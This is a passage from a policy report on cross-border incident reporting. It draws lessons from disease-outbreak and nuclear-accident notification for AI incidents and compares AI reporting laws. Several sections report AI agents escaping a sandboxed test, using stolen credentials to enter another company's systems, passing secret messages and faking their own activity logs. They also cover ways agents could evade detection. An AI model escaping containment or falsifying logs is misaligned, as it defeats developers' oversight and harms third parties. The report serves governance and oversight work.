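*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five more years and brought the total to 347 outbreaks. The medians were 20 and 32 days. Progress had slowed, but very long delays had become rarer. Before 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did.

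After the Regulations took effect in June 2007, an outbreak's daily chance of discovery was 84% higher than before, but the data can't show how much of that increase the Regulations caused. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, they found the biggest jump in 2005, when the daily chance doubled. The Regulations could have contributed to that jump too, since WHO's members adopted them in May 2005 and governments may have started preparing straight away. But news was also moving online in those years, and SARS was a recent memory. Timothy Brewer, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, gave part of the credit to better and more automated communications in comments to MDedge, in *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*.

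The same comparison found no significant change after 2007 in the delay before the public heard about an outbreak. This delay matters more for concealment than the delay in discovery, because discovering an outbreak depends mostly on clinics and laboratories, while announcing it also requires someone willing to disclose it.

Unofficial sources seem to be quicker than governments, though the evidence is weaker than people often suggest. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) covers 266 outbreaks with usable dates. Governments were first to announce 163 of them, at a median of 33 days, and other sources were first to announce the remaining 103, at a median of 23 days. The ten-day difference was not statistically significant, and governments became faster over the period.

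Several of these studies link political openness to reporting speed. McAlarnen and colleagues associate a free press with shorter delays, and Tsai and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?*, find an association with civil liberties. In the most democratic quarter of Kluberg and colleagues' sample, the median was 17 days to discovery and 23 to public communication, a gap of six days. In the least democratic quarter, it was 10 days to discovery and about 32 to communication, a gap of about 22 days. This is consistent with authoritarian governments finding outbreaks quickly and then withholding the news, but it is a hint at most, because subtracting medians is crude and the two groups had different diseases in different regions.

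All of these studies start from outbreaks that WHO eventually announced, so they omit any that governments successfully hid, just as the record of AI incidents in 2026 omits those that were never disclosed. Brewer also noted that nobody had yet shown the seemingly obvious point that faster detection leads to better outcomes.

### The decision as an inequality

A simple model pulls the cases together. A government that reports an outbreak receives help worth R and bears a cost C, mostly lost trade and travel. A government that conceals it bears neither at first, but with probability q the truth comes out, and it then pays a penalty P. P includes the trade it was trying to protect as well as the loss of trust. Reporting is worth R − C and concealment is worth −qP, so a self-interested government reports if

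R + qP > C

Suppose R = 20, P = 200 and C = 100, in any unit. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.3, then R + qP = 20 + 60 = 80, which is less than C, so the government does better by concealing. If q is 0.5, then R + qP = 20 + 100 = 120, so it does better by reporting. The two options are equal at q = 0.4.

If q stays at 0.3, reporting can still be made worthwhile by raising help above 40 or lowering the cost of reporting below 80. The penalty would have to rise from 200 to about 267, because the government discounts it by the chance of escaping it, which makes threats a poor tool wherever concealment is easy.

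Meningitis is an unusually good test of whether governments behave like this. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked how many of 54 African countries reported any cases each year. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with meningitis. Over the next seven years, the share of countries reporting cases fell by about five percentage points a year, relative to the earlier trend. In 1996 an international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, and reporting rose by about six points a year. Neither change applied to measles, and measles reporting hardly moved.

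The countries that stopped reporting were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a history of large outbreaks. A government outside the belt could plausibly claim to have no cases, but nobody would have believed that claim from a country inside it. In the model's terms, the countries that stopped reporting had a low q.

The evidence is stronger for the vaccine scheme than for the Saudi rule. The Saudi rule's effect shrinks to 3.4 points, with borderline significance, when measles is used as a comparison. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which could explain some of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that this kind of study cannot prove causation. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) also finds evidence of unwillingness to report in data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014.

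The model's biggest simplification is that it treats a country as a single decision-maker. A district health officer has to tell the province before the province can tell the capital, and the officer faces personal consequences for reporting. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 people with training in outbreak investigation across 19 Asia-Pacific countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them. Half named lack of staff as a barrier with a high impact on reporting, and participants also mentioned fear of economic or reputational damage. They were a small group of volunteers, so the percentages mean little. The finding that these fears operate below the national level is more useful, because a national government that is willing to report an outbreak may never hear about it.

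Governments also choose how hard to look for outbreaks. A government that expects to suffer for reporting has little reason to pay for good laboratories, and can then say truthfully that it found nothing. Often the decision is when to report, and a government can always defend another week of tests as responsible. The inequality has no term for the lives that a warning saves abroad, so a purely selfish government will sometimes conceal an outbreak when the world as a whole would gain from knowing.

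C can change too, because it depends on how other countries treat governments that report. The next government to find a worrying variant will remember how they treated South Africa.

### The rules since 2024

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". When a country turns down WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states. Countries likewise "should" consult WHO about events below the threshold. A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation, but the amended text describes it as "non-punitive". In the inequality, these changes raise q slightly and leave P unchanged.

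The United States had started this round of amendments with a package of proposals in January 2022. WHO's members adopted the resulting amendments while Joe Biden was president, but the Trump administration rejected them in July 2025, citing national sovereignty. The United States left WHO in January 2026. Ten other states rejected the amendments, including Germany, Canada and Italy, though seven of the eleven did so only because their parliaments had to approve them first.

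The dispute that Indonesia began now covers pathogens in general. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to WHO, but left its hardest part to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival models from the African group and the European Union, which differ over who holds samples and genetic sequences, on what terms they may share them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that talks in September produced no consensus. In November the negotiators reaffirmed the May 2027 target, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment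 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Some critics think trading pathogen samples for benefits is a mistake. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding samples gives a country little leverage, since a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that conditions on access slow research. Love would have governments demand benefits when a manufacturer needs permission to sell its product. Australia's planned AI regulator would rely on the same kind of leverage over companies that want access to the Australian market.

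### What carries over to AI

The focal point is the easiest part of disease reporting to apply to AI. It costs little, and it would have cut most of the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the Australian prime minister's office hearing about it.

Verification requests may be even more useful. They don't depend on a reluctant government volunteering information, because someone else asks the question and the government then has a deadline to reply. Suppose officials in one country find an unidentified AI agent in a hospital network. Under a rule like WHO's, they could ask a partner government whether any of its developers recognised the agent, and expect at least a holding reply within a day. The reply might contain little information, as in January 2020, but it would be on record, and a false one would embarrass the government later.

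Partners also control much of C. If the first ally to receive a prompt report of an incident bans the model, other developers and their governments will conclude, as South Africa's neighbours could in 2021, that prompt reporting is punished. The danger will sometimes justify a ban. Allies could still agree in advance not to hold a prompt report in itself against the sender, and to keep their heaviest penalties for failures to report.

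The help that a reporting country receives is harder to reproduce for AI incidents. A country with an outbreak has sick people and often wants vaccines, money or expertise. When an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian server, the US government has no victims at home and needs no help. R is then close to zero unless partners can offer something else that the US government wants, such as their own test results.

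The chance of discovery differs even more, and it is lower for AI capabilities than for incidents. Travellers carry viruses across borders, and a nuclear release drifts across them and sets off other countries' detectors. An AI incident may leave traces on the victim's machines, as it did at Hugging Face. A test result showing that an unreleased model can break encryption leaves no trace outside the company. If q, the chance of discovery, is 0.05, even a penalty of 1,000 adds only 50 to the left side of the inequality, so with R = 20 and C = 100 concealment is still the better choice. Threatening governments or companies with punishment will therefore do little to encourage capability reports. Lowering the cost of reporting, increasing the return for it, or having outside testers see the results for themselves would do more.

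Developers are in a similar position to Wuhan's hospitals and local officials, because they know first and have their own reasons to delay reporting. A treaty between governments does not bind developers directly, just as the International Health Regulations did not bind district health officers. Home governments therefore have to use domestic law to require developers to report.

The confidential stage before WHO publicly declares an emergency is a better model for capability reports than the declaration itself. WHO declares emergencies publicly because millions of people may need to change what they do, whereas announcing a dangerous AI capability can help people who would misuse it.

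Indonesia's complaint could easily come up again with AI. A country whose systems an AI agent has attacked might give its logs to the developer, which might then use them to build a better security product and charge the country for it. Allied governments could agree in advance on what the supplier of such data gets in return. For influenza viruses, governments reached such an agreement only four years after Indonesia had stopped sharing samples.

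## Fast notice and outside detection: lessons from nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents provide the clearest examples of governments disclosing something because foreigners had already detected it. Wind carries radioactive dust from a burning reactor across borders, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it without the source country's permission.

### Chernobyl in hours

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at about 1.24am on Saturday, April 26, 1986, during a turbine experiment, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* (GlobalSpec). Moscow told no other government over the weekend. On Monday morning, workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast, set off radiation monitors after walking across open ground. Staff thought their own plant was leaking and evacuated everyone they could spare.

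The times below are Moscow time, two hours ahead of Swedish time. WISE International is the source for the alarm at Forsmark, the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) for what the Swedish authorities did next, and *Time* for the Soviet announcement.

| Moscow time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 26, about 1.24am | 0 | Unit 4 explodes |
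| April 28, 9am | 56 | First alarm at Forsmark |
| April 28, noon | 59 | Sweden's radiation institute learns of the readings |
| April 28, 3pm | 62 | Swedish defence scientists report that the source is in the Soviet Union |
| April 28, 9pm | 68 | Soviet television announces the accident |

The defence scientists needed only 45 minutes to narrow down the source. They already ran a network of air filters to detect secret nuclear weapons tests, and the mix of radioactive substances on the Stockholm filter could only have come from a reactor. Each morning, Sweden's weather institute also sent them the computed path of the air reaching Stockholm. That day's air had crossed Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

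Sweden could have known a day earlier. Some of its 25 permanent radiation stations recorded a rise on Sunday, but nobody collected their data systematically until Monday. OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach similarly went unread, but for far longer.

According to Time, Soviet officials told Scandinavian governments for six hours that nothing had happened. A newsreader then read a four-sentence statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor, but not when it happened or how much radiation escaped. UPI (1986) reported that the White House had apparently heard nothing through diplomatic channels, and that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident.

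The order of events strongly suggests that the Swedish measurements forced the announcement. The Soviet government might have said something eventually, since it had already evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat. But it also evacuated thousands of people after a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, and it didn't admit that accident until 1989. Most of the 1957 fallout had landed inside the country.

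### What the 1986 convention requires

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear energy, adopted a treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on ships and submarines. It also covers plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, the storage and transport of fuel and waste, radioactive materials for medicine, farming and industry, and nuclear power sources in spacecraft. The state must notify even if a private company runs the plant.

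A state has to notify only when radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty gives no figure for how much radiation is significant, and the state that had the accident makes the first judgment.

That state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that the release may physically affect. It can warn those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the warning to the other members. The first message needs only the nature, time and location of the accident. A fuller account follows "promptly", covering the facility, the known or assumed cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and the expected course of the release. The state need only supply what it knows at the time,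 and it sends updates as it learns more. The Medicare breach also called for a short first notice followed by a fuller account.

Under Article 8, a country with no nuclear industry can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if its neighbour has a nuclear industry but stays outside the treaty. The drafters knew that some governments would never promise to report, so they planned for others to monitor them.

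Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the main list, including those with nuclear weapons, but they don't have to. In a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), B. Moser calls this omission regrettable and explains that the nuclear powers would not accept international rules for their military sector. India complained about the omission when it signed. Governments will probably want the same exemption for military and intelligence uses of AI, and a voluntary clause would at least give them a way to report if they change their minds.

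### Why agreement came quickly, and what it cost

Governments discussed a binding agreement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They expected it to take too long, so they settled for guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. After Chernobyl, with those guidelines to work from, negotiators finished two treaties in four months, one on notification and one on assistance.

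The vague wording also helped. States did not have to agree on a radioactivity threshold or a deadline in hours, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons out of the treaty. A state that stays silent faces no penalty. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of that when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It is also much easier to promise to report an accident than to promise to meet a safety standard. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how safely countries must run their reactors, took until 1994.

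Membership is now nearly complete. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including 31 countries with an operating nuclear power plant.

Because the trigger is loose, a government can stay silent and plausibly deny breaking any rule. The convention does not require governments to report a release that is serious at home but harmless abroad, or a near miss that releases nothing. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a law journal note, proposed amending the convention to cover incidents as well as accidents.

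States have used Article 2, the mandatory part of the convention, very little, and it is unclear whether any state has ever sent a notice under it. Fukushima was the obvious occasion to do so, but Japan provided its information under Article 3, the voluntary clause, according to a footnote in the IAEA's report on the accident, IAEA (2011).

According to the same footnote, however, the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the treaties. The system includes a centre that countries can reach at any hour, official contacts in each country and, since 1989, a manual on who sends what to whom. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA point out that several events fell outside the strict scope of the conventions, and that the IAEA built practical arrangements that could deal with them anyway. An AI agreement with a weak legal duty could still be worth having if it produced similar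 contacts and routines.

### Fukushima: quick notice, slow understanding

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake struck off Japan at 2.46pm local time, and at 3.36pm a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its operator, TEPCO, notified officials six minutes later that the plant had lost power. The IAEA acted without waiting for Japan to call. Its seismic safety centre had already warned that the earthquake might have damaged four nuclear plants, and by 4.21pm its emergency staff were in contact with Japan's nuclear regulator. At 5.06pm, 90 minutes after the flood, the IAEA posted the first message for other governments on a secure website. Within another two hours it had asked weather centres to model where a release might go.

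By early June the website carried more than 950 messages from Japan, but foreign governments had complained about what they were learning and when. The IAEA's head flew to Tokyo on March 17, partly to press for timely official information, and the agency posted liaison officers there to improve communication with the regulator. The United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. In April, South Korea protested that Japan had given it no proper warning before TEPCO released contaminated water into the sea.

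Japan was also slow to recognise how bad the accident was. Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public promptly how serious a nuclear event is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with levels 1 to 3 classed as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Japan's regulator provisionally rated Fukushima at 4 on March 12, then raised it to 5 on March 18 and to 7, the same level as Chernobyl, on April 12. France's regulator had publicly put it at 6 by March 15.

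Much of the radiation had escaped by the end of March, so the final rating largely described a release that had already happened. Raising the rating also made the accident seem to be getting worse, when much of the change came from officials learning more. An AI incident would pose the same problem, because on the first day nobody may know what an agent took or whether it is still active. A first report could give a range of severity and a time for the next update, so that a later correction does not look like a new disaster or a cover-up.

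Part of the trouble at Fukushima began in 2006, five years before the earthquake, when an attempt to bring Japan's emergency rules closer to international standards failed. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, it failed partly because officials had persuaded people living near the plants that a major accident would not happen and did not know how to explain that they were preparing for one. AI companies that tell customers their agents are safely contained may find it similarly awkward to set up a hotline for reporting escapes.

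Japan never invoked the convention on assistance either, and IAEA experts criticised it for that, according to the Inquirer's *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*. A government in a crisis may not want foreign help enough to request it formally.

### A cloud without an owner

Around the start of October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from spent nuclear fuel. The levels were far too low to hurt anyone in Europe. The IAEA asked governments whether an accident in their country could explain it, and none said yes.

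The measurements found almost no radioactive material except ruthenium, which suggested the source was a plant that processes spent fuel, since a damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances too. French scientists used wind patterns to trace the release to the region between the Volga and the Urals, and later work narrowed that to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia's own weather service had measured raised levels near Mayak. Rosatom, the state company that owns the plant, denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

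Europe therefore learned from detection roughly what had happened and where, but could not get anyone to admit it. Sweden was in a much stronger position in 1986, because the contamination was so heavy that farmers kept cows indoors and nobody could ignore it. The convention would have been little use in 2017 even if the Russian government had known that Mayak was responsible, because Russia could have argued that a harmless trace had no "safety significance" for another state.

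AI incidents will often look more like the ruthenium cloud. A victim's evidence may point to one developer without proving that it was responsible, and if the damage is modest, the developer's government has little reason to help establish who was.

### What operators tell each other in private

The nuclear industry shares most of what it learns from mistakes confidentially. After the Three Mile Island accident, the IAEA set up an Incident Reporting System in 1983, which it now runs jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Regulators in nearly all countries with nuclear power report faults and near misses, their causes, and the lessons they draw. The database holds more than 4,000 reports. Only regulators and other approved users can read them, although the two agencies publish summaries.

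Plant operators founded their own organization, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Every company or country with an operating commercial nuclear power plant belongs to it. Members share reports of events and send teams of experienced staff to inspect each other's plants, and WANO keeps the findings confidential.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database does a similar job for stolen, lost and smuggled radioactive material. About 145 states take part, and they reported 4,243 incidents from 1993 through 2023, of which 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. But only 31 states reported any incidents in 2023. Some of the others may have had none to report or may not have looked for them.

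An operator has good reasons to tell its peers about a mistake that it would never publish. Its peers understand how the fault happened, cannot fine or sue the operator, and send useful reports in return. Most importantly, one company's accident can hurt every operator. Germany shut eight reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

That shared interest is weaker among AI developers because, unlike power plants in different countries, they compete for the same customers. An embarrassing incident at OpenAI may benefit Anthropic. But developers still share some interest in preventing each other's incidents, since the regulator that Australia announced after OpenAI's breach would cover every frontier company.

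Governments also have concerns about private exchange. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes a lot of trust because each side risks revealing something sensitive. Exchanging information about how AI agents escape their test environments would face the same difficulty.

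Secrecy also makes these systems hard to judge. The Incident Reporting System has received roughly 80 reports a year from about 440 reactors worldwide, and outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects good operation or poor reporting. Countries that review each other in private can also become too polite. In April 2005, a review meeting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety concluded that every country attending was complying with it. The following year, an attempt by Japan, a party to the convention, to fix its emergency rules failed.

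An AI arrangement would need both kinds of channel. A private exchange suits near misses and engineering lessons, but it would not have helped Sweden in 1986, because a government hiding an accident from its neighbours won't enter it in a database.

### What could serve as radiation monitors for AI

Radioactive fallout makes good evidence because the country responsible cannot recall or edit it. Several countries can measure it independently and compare results, and its composition helps to show what kind of facility it came from. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect. No evidence left by an AI system has all these advantages, but some has a few of them.

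Victims' logs are the closest equivalent to outside detection of a nuclear accident. An agent that enters a computer system usually leaves a record of connections, commands and copied files, and Hugging Face found its intruders before OpenAI knew they were there. But a victim may not keep logs, and an intruder with enough access can delete or alter them. Logs can also go unread, as seems to have happened at Services Australia for nearly three months. Even a good log may show only the last machine the agent used, and Hugging Face could not name its attacker from the evidence it had.

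Cloud companies and network providers see more, and could notice one customer's machines probing hundreds of unrelated systems or the same pattern of attack in several countries. But encryption hides most of the content, and privacy law limits how closely providers may look. Heavy traffic from an AI agent can also resemble heavy traffic from any other source. Some of the best-placed companies have a conflict of interest too. Google, for example, runs a large cloud business and develops Gemini, so it would sometimes be reporting on itself.

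Independent evaluators can find dangers that leave no trace outside the company, and for capability reports they may be the only outside detectors. They also depend on the developer more than other outside detectors do, because it normally decides which model they test, when, and with what access. Sweden, by contrast, could check its own air filters for radiation without the Soviet Union's permission. Evaluators who test one version of a model will also miss any new capabilities in a later, stronger version.

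Agent identifiers would work more like aircraft transponders, which identify planes to air traffic controllers. Each agent would attach a signed code to its requests, and a victim could use the code to find the developer. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment may send requests without the code, and people who run a freely downloadable model can remove the code. A missing identifier would be a warning sign only if nearly all legitimate agents carried one.

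Linking evidence of a harm to its cause is a further problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents and found that a rule works only if someone holds the data it depends on. For some of the worst risks, nobody can see both the cause and the harm. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but not know what that person does next, while the police may find the weapon but not know that a model was involved. With Chernobyl, by contrast, the radioactive material on the Stockholm filter was both the harm and the evidence of its cause.

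Several weak detectors can be useful together. Suppose each of the four has an independent 30% chance of exposing a given incident. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Even two would give 51%, which is above the 40% at which reporting became the better choice in the earlier example of a government hiding an outbreak. The true figure would be lower, because the detectors can fail together. For example, an agent skilled enough to wipe a victim's logs could probably also remove its own identifier.

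When nobody has yet used a dangerous capability, three of the four detectors have nothing to find. Only the evaluators could discover it, and on the same assumption their chance of doing so is 30%, short of the 40%. Governments that want capability reports would therefore gain more from guaranteed testing access than from better network monitoring. For incidents, they could borrow from Article 8 and help partners with weak systems keep proper logs, starting with the public agencies least likely to notice an intruder.

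## Deciding what must be reported

A duty to report needs a trigger, the condition under which a developer or government must report an event or test result. The trigger in the nuclear convention is vague, and states have hardly used it. California's AI law sets a precise trigger using a casualty figure and a dollar figure, and state officials decided that it did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

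### The definitions compared

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the causal link fairly easy to show, but one of those harms must have happened, so a model that copied itself onto a stranger's server and then did nothing would probably not qualify.

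California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
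- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone gets hurt.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, follow the Californian model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, says SB 53 inspired both. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider reporting trigger. It would have covered a model that acted without a user asking it to, if this was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

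US federal agencies have taken a broader but voluntary approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, which it calls "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaches the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

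The federal definition leaves out agents that misbehave because an outsider hijacked them, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. That exclusion makes sense for engineers studying why agents disobey, but a cross-border trigger should cover hijacked agents too, because a hospital with an agent intruding in its network has the same problem whether or not the agent was hijacked.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has 2024 definitions meant for use across borders. They define an AI incident as involving actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is in effect a standard form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. It would help governments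 compare reports, but it does not require anyone to submit one.

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and used stolen credentials to get into another company's systems.

| Definition | Force | What it requires | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | Binding | One of four kinds of harm | Disputed |
| California "critical safety incident" | Binding | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | No, according to state officials |
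| New York and Illinois | Binding from 2027 | Modelled on California | Probably not |
| US federal "control incident" | Voluntary | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls | Yes |
| OECD "AI incident" | Voluntary | Actual harm, including to property or legal rights | Probably; otherwise a hazard |

The only definition that clearly covers the breach is one that no company has to follow.

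### Why California and the EU reached different answers

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for reporting was the deception clause, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

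The exclusion may be narrower than that. It covers a test designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. A lawyer could argue that the clause applied if the episode also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's officials evidently read it differently, since their office told the newspaper that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

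*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". In November California's attorney general sued the company, describing the problem as a public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. If that figure is right, a rule that requires reports only after injuries can miss many incidents.

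Even a report that meets California's threshold might not leave the country. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state may share reports with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption is hard to apply to it. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI never meant this test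 to leave its own network.

Even without the exemption, someone would have to show one of the listed harms. The Act gives no figure for "serious harm to property", and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether stolen credentials qualify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models supports reporting, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the events its signatories should report.

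Allied governments could avoid this argument by naming the event that must be reported, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. An engineer can tell on the first day whether that happened.

### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go to other countries, then walked ten incidents through them. Their eight criteria amount to these questions, asked in order:

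1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the event fall outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often do?
3. Is it one of a few kinds that go abroad immediately, namely help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or a developer losing control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
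6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

An incident ends up as "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, or "discard".

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
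|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users made sexualised fake images of real people with Grok | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| Researchers found an exposed database on a platform for agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots linked to psychological harm | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Harm not severe enough to escalate |
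| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard | Outside scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites seeded chatbots' training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

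From these cases and their reading of the EU and Californian laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause under-detection.

Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger comes earlier. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer cannot observe the harm that would trigger a report.

Other rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the fake images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, but all of them together rate 4 or 5.

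Some legal thresholds are impossible to apply under time pressure. An on-call engineer cannot tell whether a model has infringed EU duties protecting fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but are high enough to exclude many serious incidents. For example, a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

Finally, most rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this happens every week in many countries at once, a rule written for discrete events will require either constant reports or none.

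The ricin case also shows a weakness in the framework itself. The framework's first test is whether AI caused the incident, so it excluded the case for lack of confirmation. Police in India cannot read a developer's logs, so they may never be able to confirm AI's role alone. A suspected AI link to a serious attack should lead to an inquiry to the developer's home government, and the case should stay open until that government answers.

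A walkthrough like this can expose unworkable rules with a single case. It is weaker evidence that the rules lead to the right decisions, because the same people wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the outcomes, with no independent answer to compare with theirs. For example, the fake images and the psychological harm both "escalated" on severity once the team grouped them, yet the paper also reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Another team could have followed the same rules and sent out an alert. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might disagree and recommend exercises with outside participants.

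The sample also cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because most of the ten cases were already notorious. Measuring that rate would require applying the same questions to hundreds of unremarkable events.

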